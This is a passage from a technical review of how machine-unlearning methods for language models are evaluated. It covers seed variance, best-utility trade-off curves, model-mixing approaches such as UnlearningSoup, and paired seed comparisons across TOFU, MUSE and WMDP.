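Forget quality is a p-value, which partly explains its spread. On this small set, doubling the gap between the unlearned and retrained models from 0.15 to 0.30 lowers forget quality from 0.81 to 0.055. Model utility doesn't use a p-value, so its spread is harder to dismiss. Timing may contribute, since the model declines steeply after a few updates of plain ascent on this set, and a small difference in the original model could determine whether a run ends before or after that decline.

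Lanyon and colleagues also explain why extra unlearning seeds can't replace extra training seeds. Suppose a study trains $I$ original models and runs unlearning $J$ times from each. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance that comes from the original models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance between unlearning runs from the same model. If these are 4 and 1, then ten unlearning runs from one original model give a variance of 4.1. One run from each of ten original models gives 0.5. However many times the researcher repeats the unlearning from a single model, the variance never falls below 4.

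This argument matters only if the original model contributes much of the variation. The language-model experiment can't show that it does, because it used one unlearning run per original model and so mixed the two sources of randomness. The clearest evidence comes from Lanyon and colleagues' image-classification tests, which used 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds each. The training seed mattered more for most methods, but the unlearning seed usually mattered more for one method that assigns random labels to the forget set. None of those methods used gradient ascent.

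### Reporting the whole trade-off

One remedy for arbitrary settings is to run many of them and report the best utility at each level of forgetting. Shkabrii and colleagues did this for seven methods on eight tasks. The tasks came from TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and a test of whether a model still shows traces of random noise added during its training. They tried about 2,400 settings, roughly 43 per method and task, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. They widened each search until its runs ranged from almost no change to the target level of forgetting.

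The forgetting score runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, which is the retrained model where one exists. The utility score is the unlearned model's utility divided by the original model's. Both scores are capped at 1. Each method's curve shows, for each level of forgetting, the best utility among all its runs that forget at least that much. The area under the curve summarises the method's performance.

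Suppose a method has three runs:

- Run A has forgetting of 0.5 and utility of 0.9.
- Run B has forgetting of 0.8 and utility of 0.5.
- Run C has forgetting of 1.0 and utility of 0.6.

Run B doesn't affect the curve, because run C is better on both measures. The curve is at 0.9 up to a forgetting level of 0.5 and at 0.6 from there to 1, so the area under it is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75.

This removes the need to choose a single setting for each method. By this measure, the ascent baselines did worse than the best method but still had some success. The paper's own method, PINT, trains the model so that its internal representations carry less information about the next token. It averaged 0.95, while the six other methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, each averaged 0.90 or less.

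Plain gradient ascent had its most striking result on MUSE-News, where it kept 83% of the original model's utility at a setting that reproduced the forgotten articles no better than a retrained model. PINT kept 91% and RMU 68%. In the original MUSE experiments, gradient ascent kept none. Shkabrii and colleagues varied only its learning rate, and their running times imply ten epochs per run, so the improvement didn't require stopping early. A low enough learning rate probably had the same effect.

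The choice of forgetting score also matters. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead asked questions about the forgotten articles, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before its answers were as poor as the retrained model's. Plain ascent can stop a model from reciting an article with a fairly small loss of utility, but removing the facts causes a much larger loss.

Even a full curve depends on how widely the hyperparameters were searched. Shkabrii and colleagues tuned gradient difference's retain weight on TOFU and in the noise test, but on MUSE and WMDP they varied only its learning rate. That includes MUSE-Books, where *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a retain weight equivalent to 100. Shkabrii and colleagues searched more broadly for NPO, tuning its $\beta$ in every test, its retain weight on TOFU and WMDP, and its type of retain loss on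 MUSE and WMDP. Gradient difference might therefore do better with an equally broad search. They did not test GA+KL.

The area can also hide the part of the curve that a user needs. If a second method has a single run, with full forgetting and a utility of 0.7, its area is 0.70, so it ranks below the method in the example, at 0.75. But it is the better choice for anyone who requires full forgetting. The area also does not measure reliability. A method with one good setting out of 43 can have the same curve as a method that works at almost all of them, though the second would be far easier to use on a new task.

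Reporting a curve doesn't remove the bias from choosing runs by their final score, because each point is still the best of many runs on the test itself. All the runs on a task also used the same random seed. The gap between 0.95 and 0.90 is more believable than a gap of the same size on one task because it is an average over several tasks, but small differences on individual tasks may be noise.

### Mixing models instead of retuning

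*UnlearningSoup* offers a less compute-intensive remedy by training a few models and searching among mixtures of their parameters. Like Wang and colleagues' calibrated comparison, it moves an over-unlearned model part of the way back towards the original, but it looks for the best balance between forgetting and retention instead of a fixed level of retention.

The faster version, EfficientSoup, starts with two models unlearned at default settings that differ only in their random seeds. It first mixes the better one with the original model, narrowing down the proportions much as a binary search does, and then mixes the result with the other unlearned model. To compare mixtures, it uses extraction strength on the forget set ($e_F$) and on the retain set ($e_R$):

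$$100\sqrt{e_F^2 + (1 - e_R)^2}$$

Lower scores are better. For example, a mixture with $e_F = 0.1$ and $e_R = 0.8$ scores about 22. Checking a mixture takes about three seconds for the smallest Llama model, whereas a gradient difference training run takes about ten minutes. The whole procedure used 0.40 GPU-hours, compared with 1.27 for seven tuning runs.

The next table shows the paper's overall score for forgetting and retention on TOFU's 10% set. Higher scores are better, and "Tuned" means the best of seven runs.

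| Model | GradDiff, tuned | GradDiff, mixed | NPO, tuned | NPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.12 | 7.36 | 5.72 | 7.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.64 | 7.78 | 6.19 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.23 | 7.19 | 6.62 | 6.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.32 | 7.18 | 5.46 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.37 | 7.29 | 5.77 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.01 | 7.16 | 6.83 | 7.05 |

Gradient difference beats NPO on three of the six models after tuning, and on all six after mixing. Mixing also cuts the average lead of weighted gradient ascent, which gives a token less weight as it becomes unlikely, over gradient difference from 1.14 to 0.21. Much of the apparent weakness of gradient difference in the tuned runs therefore came from overshooting, which mixing can partly reverse.

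The overall score is a questionable basis for ranking, though, because it favours uneven results. It is the root mean square of a forgetting score and a retention score, apparently each out of 10, so a model with 10 for forgetting and 0 for retention would get 7.07, more than a model with 6 for each. This imbalance can't explain at least one of the gradient difference results. The mixed Llama-3.2-3B model scored about 25 on the extraction-strength formula, so its extraction strength on the retain set must have been at least 0.75.

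Mixing improved the model's answers about forgotten authors much less. A language model scored these answers for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. The original models scored between 5.0 and 6.3, but gradient difference scored at most 0.4 after tuning and between 0.5 and 2.2 after mixing. NPO did better after mixing on every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient difference could therefore be competitive at removing the answers but still leave the model incoherent when asked about those authors.

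The results on MUSE and WMDP are less favourable to gradient difference too. On MUSE-Books, mixing raised its retained score from 29 to 34, but NPO's rose from 37 to 43. Gradient difference still scored zero for remembering the novels, so it could probably have been moved further back towards the original model. On MUSE-News and WMDP, it also forgot more than NPO and retained less, with or without mixing.

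Mixing models seems to reduce the dependence on settings. On Llama-3.2-3B, *UnlearningSoup* also mixed pairs of models trained with different learning rates or retain weights instead of different seeds, and the overall score stayed between 7.69 and 7.78. This covers only one model and a few settings, including just two retain weights, 0.5 and 1. The paper didn't test plain gradient ascent or GA+KL, so we don't know whether mixing helps those baselines.

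### Repeating runs with new seeds

Neither a full curve nor a mixture shows whether a result would hold with a different training seed. Lanyon and colleagues recommend using several. This is feasible on the small benchmarks, since training a new 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU took them about ten minutes. But running five seeds for each of Shkabrii and colleagues' 2,400 settings would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, so it would be more realistic to repeat only the settings that end up on the curve.

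Five seeds may still be too few for gradient ascent. If model utility varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.09. If two methods both vary this much and their runs are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.13. Their true averages would have to be roughly 0.25 apart for five runs of each to separate them reliably, but many published leads are below 0.1.

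Starting both methods from the same set of original models can help because it cancels out some of the variation. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a paired comparison over three seeds to test whether its added loss term made SimNPO harder to reverse by retraining. The recovery score fell by 0.10 on average (standard deviation 0.03) and fell for every seed. No comparable paired test ranks gradient ascent, gradient difference and GA+KL against NPO. The seed study's results for plain ascent on TOFU's 1% set support reporting a wide range of outcomes rather than a rank.
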